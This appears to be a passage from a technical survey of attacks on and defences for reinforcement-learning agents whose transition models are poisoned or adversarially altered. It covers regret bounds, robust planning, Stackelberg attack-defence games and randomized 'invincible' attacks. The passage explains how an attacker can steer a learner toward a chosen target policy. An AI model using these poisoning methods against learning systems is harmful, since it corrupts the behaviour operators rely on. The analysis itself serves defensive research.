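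where $P_t$ is the transition model in episode $t$, $k$ runs over the steps of the episode, and the maximum covers the states available at that step. The minimum over $P'$ means that the measure compares each episode with whichever fixed model fits the whole sequence best. That model need not be the original.

If the attacker poisons every episode in the same way, the poisoned model fits best and $C^P$ is zero. $C^P$ is largest when half the episodes are poisoned, and it is the same for 90 percent as for 10 percent. Jin and colleagues also measure regret against the best policy for the environments the learner actually faced. Under a constant attack, that best policy is the target policy, so the guarantee reliably leads the learner to the policy the attacker chose.

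The bound is also very loose. In full, it multiplies $C^P$ by $L|S|^4|A|$ and a logarithm, where $L$ is the episode length and $|S|$ counts the states at different steps separately. For ten-step episodes with two states and two actions, $|S|$ is 20 and the multiplier is 3.2 million before the logarithm. Poisoning "stay" in a single episode contributes about 12 to $C^P$, so even one poisoned episode in a million makes the bound exceed the maximum possible regret. The theorem is more useful for showing how regret grows with corruption than for predicting how a particular learner would perform.

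*Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) extends such results to large environments in which the learner chooses from a class of possible models. Its algorithm's regret includes a term $CHd$, where $H$ is the episode length and $d$ measures the complexity of the class, and a lower bound shows that this term is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. If $C$ is unknown, the developer sets a tolerance. A higher tolerance covers stronger attacks but weakens the guarantee when there is no attack.

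*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) presents a version of Q-learning in which corruption adds only an error proportional to the fraction of corrupted samples. This result is for false rewards only, and the paper leaves false transitions to future work.

### Fully adversarial transitions

Learning becomes much harder if the transitions can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. Jin and colleagues cite two results that show this. Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that low regret is computationally hard to achieve even if the learner sees the full transitions and losses after each episode. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner that sees only the losses along its own path must incur regret of order $\min\{T,\sqrt{2^L T}\}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes and $L$ is the number of steps in each. For 40-step episodes,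 $2^{40}$ is about a trillion, so in the worst case regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes for about the first trillion episodes.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found the exact rate, up to logarithms. Their algorithm has regret of order

$$\sqrt{(|S||A|)^K\,T},$$

where $K$ is the episode length and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions at each step. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The algorithm does not estimate transition rows, because an average of changing rows can be a poor guide to any of them. It estimates how likely each policy is to produce each complete path through an episode. The number of paths grows exponentially with the episode length, and so does the regret.

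Wang and colleagues also show that the best policy may need memory of earlier states. For example, the first state of an episode might reveal which transitions the adversary has chosen. In a small test case that alternates between two transition models over five episodes, the best policy without memory loses an average of 0.4 per episode, while one with memory loses nothing.

With two states, two actions and ten steps, $(|S||A|)^K$ is about a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret falls to 0.1 per episode only after about 100 million episodes. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, obtain a better rate when the adversary controls only $\Lambda$ fixed steps of each episode. Their motivating examples include a network with one vulnerable router. If the adversarial steps are consecutive,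 the regret over $T$ episodes of length $H$ is of order

$$H\sqrt{(|S||A|)^{\Lambda+1}\,T}.$$

If one step in ten is adversarial, the same calculation gives 160,000 episodes instead of 100 million. If the learner does not know which steps are vulnerable, its regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

This model limits when the adversary can interfere but lets it change any row. An attacker who alters "stay" in High does so whenever the agent is there, so nearly every step counts as adversarial. Both 2026 papers also measure regret against the best fixed policy under the altered transitions, as Jin and colleagues do. These algorithms can cope with dynamics that keep changing, but they too will learn the attacker's target if the dynamics are consistently false.

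### Planning for the worst case

A planner can hedge by treating the model it receives as one of many possible models. In a robust MDP, the planner specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of transition models and chooses the policy with the best worst-case score:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P'\in\mathcal{U}}\;\rho(\pi,P')$$

The problem is easiest to solve if the set is rectangular, meaning that each row can vary independently of the others. The planner can then find the worst case one state at a time with a modified Bellman equation.

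Planning for the worst case often fails to stop a targeted attack. Suppose the planner receives the model in which "stay" leads to High with probability 0.25 and "leave" does so with probability 0.5, and it allows for an error of 0.1 in every row. In the worst case these probabilities fall to 0.15 and 0.4, so the planner still chooses "leave". More generally, if a rectangular uncertainty set includes the received model, the worst case for "stay" is no better than the poisoned row. The planner will adopt the target policy unless it allows for more error in the target policy's rows.

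The planner gains a limit on its losses from errors in the rows it uses. If the chance of getting from Low to High is also at least 0.4, "leave" will score at least 0.4. But this does not recover the 0.833 that "stay" would have scored.

Hedging can defeat the attack if the planner has less data on the target's actions. Suppose it estimates the transitions from 1,000 records of "stay" and ten of "leave", and plans with values two standard errors below its estimates. Its pessimistic estimate of the chance of reaching High is then 0.22 for the poisoned "stay" and 0.18 for "leave", so it chooses "stay". However, the attacker could overcome this protection by falsifying 69 percent of the "stay" records instead of 65 percent.

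A defender who knows which physical changes are possible can do better. For example, the setting described earlier lowers the chance for "stay" to $0.9-x$ and raises the chance for "leave" to $0.5+x$. The attacker sets $x$ to 0.26, which gives "leave" a margin of 0.1. If the defender knows that the true $x$ lies between 0 and 0.26, the worst-case score is 0.58 for "stay" and 0.5 for "leave". The robust planner therefore chooses "stay", although "leave" looks better in the poisoned model. This works because the uncertainty set extends from the poisoned model only towards the original.

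This set is not rectangular, because $x$ determines both rows. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study such sets for an agent that can learn while it acts, assuming the true model stays fixed. They prove that any learner with low regret on every model in the set achieves the best possible worst-case average reward. This equals the lowest value, across the models in the set, of the best score an agent could earn if it knew the model. In the example, this minimum occurs at $x=0.2$, where both actions lead to High with probability 0.7 and score 0.625. A learner can therefore guarantee 0.625 in the long run, compared with 0.58 for always choosing "stay".

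Exploration can make an agent's total reward fall further and further behind the guaranteed average. Wang and Si limit this shortfall to a constant by combining planning with a statistical test. The agent follows the best policy for the worst-case model and checks whether its experience fits that model. If it doesn't, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Each stage is longer than the last, and false alarms become rarer.

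All of this requires the agent to learn from the true environment, so it suits a planner that received a poisoned model but acts in the true environment. If the attacker also controls the feedback, the agent will learn the poisoned value of $x$.

### Optimal attack and defence

The methods described so far treat the attacker's interference as an error of limited size. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead models the attacker as an opponent who responds to the victim's policy. The attacker may be able to change the environment's state, the victim's observation of it, the victim's action or the reward. Changing the state after a transition has the same effect as drawing it from altered transition probabilities. The model includes a list of the manipulations the attacker can make in each situation without arousing suspicion.

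When the victim follows a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is itself an MDP, with four decision points for each step of the victim's MDP. McMahan and colleagues prove that the attacker can find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The attack can aim to minimise the victim's reward or to maximise how often the victim's actions match a target policy. These are test-time attacks rather than poisoning because they don't change the victim's policy.

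The defender has to choose the policy that does best after the attacker responds. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other reacts. Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. Without such attacks, the defender can solve the game in polynomial time if the horizon is finite and the state is fully observed. The defender works backwards from the last step, finding the attacker's best response to each action in each state and then picking the action with the best outcome.

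McMahan and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid with a goal in the far corner and patches of lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored corners. Without an attack, the victim's best route earned 3 points. Attacks reduced this to 0 by changing the victim's position, to −100 by falsifying its observations and to −160 by replacing its actions. The optimal defence was a route that passed between the two unmonitored corners. It still earned 3 points because, on this grid, the safe route was just as short.

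The same reasoning can lead a defender to adopt the attacker's target policy. Suppose an attacker in the two-state example can send the agent to Low whenever it chooses "stay", but cannot interfere with "leave". While the attacker is present, "stay" scores 0.333 and "leave" scores 0.5, so the optimal defence is to choose "leave". If the agent kept doing so once the attacker was gone, it would receive 0.333 less reward per step than it could. McMahan and colleagues also warn that an optimal defence may be of little use against a very powerful attacker. They conclude that victims need better detection, which would leave attackers fewer feasible manipulations.

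### An attack that claims to be invincible

A victim that knows how an attack works might try to undo it. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue that an attacker can prevent this by choosing the false dynamics at random. In one of their examples, a country sends drones to find out whether an opponent has strong air defences. The opponent flips a coin to decide whether to show strong defences, whatever it really has, so the country learns nothing from the drones.

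In the formal model, nature draws the true transition model $X$ from a known list with known probabilities. The attacker draws a false model $Y$ with probabilities that may depend on $X$, and the victim trains in $Y$ before acting in $X$. Within a budget for the changes, the attacker minimises the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, which measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$. The victim knows the attacker's probabilities and responds as well as it can.

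Lu and colleagues prove that the victim's expected loss is at least

$$R\ge\varepsilon\,P_e,$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that even the best guess at $X$ is wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is a minimum loss from using any policy other than the best one for $X$. The proof assumes that every possible model has a different optimal policy. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a lower limit on $P_e$ when $Y$ reveals little. This limit can be loose. With two equally likely models and no information, the true $P_e$ is 0.5, but the inequality guarantees only 0.227.

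"Invincible" therefore means that no way of using the training data can remove the expected loss. The attack may still be detectable, and the loss can be small. Lu and colleagues report an average loss of 44.3 percent of the optimal value in one three-state test. But suppose that "stay" leads to High with probability 0.9 or 0.25, each equally likely, and that the attacker shows one of the two at random. An informed victim ignores the training and chooses "stay", which scores 0.617 on average, compared with 0.5 for "leave". Knowing the true probability would raise the average only to 0.667, so the attack lowers the victim's average score by 0.05.

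The example also shows that denying information is different from installing a policy. An attacker who wanted "leave" would have failed, because the victim falls back on its prior beliefs, which the attacker does not choose. Lu and colleagues aim only to maximise the victim's loss.

Their argument for randomness is also weaker than it seems. A victim can reverse a fixed rule only if the rule gives each true model a different false one. An attacker who always showed the same false model, with no randomness, would also reveal nothing about the true one. The smallest non-target-only attack comes close to this. For a margin of 0.1, it lowers the chance that "stay" leads to High to 0.25 whenever the true chance is higher. A victim who knew the method and saw exactly 0.25 could suspect an attack but could not work out the original value.

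The experiments do not compare the two kinds of attack fairly. In a grid-world test with Q-learning, Lu and colleagues assume that the victim can reverse the fixed attack but follows the false policy it learned under the random one. They also suggest that an attacker could carry out the random attack simply by shuffling the labels of the states that the victim observes. In their three-state test, however, rewards lie between 1.0 and 1.3 in one state, 2.0 and 2.3 in another, and 3.0 and 3.3 in the third, so a victim that knows the reward table can tell which state it is really in unless the attacker also hides the rewards.

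The guarantee depends mainly on the victim having no other source of information and no chance to learn after training. With a trusted record of the original dynamics, or a few tries of "stay" in the real environment, the victim in the two-state example could soon tell a transition probability of 0.9 from one of 0.25.
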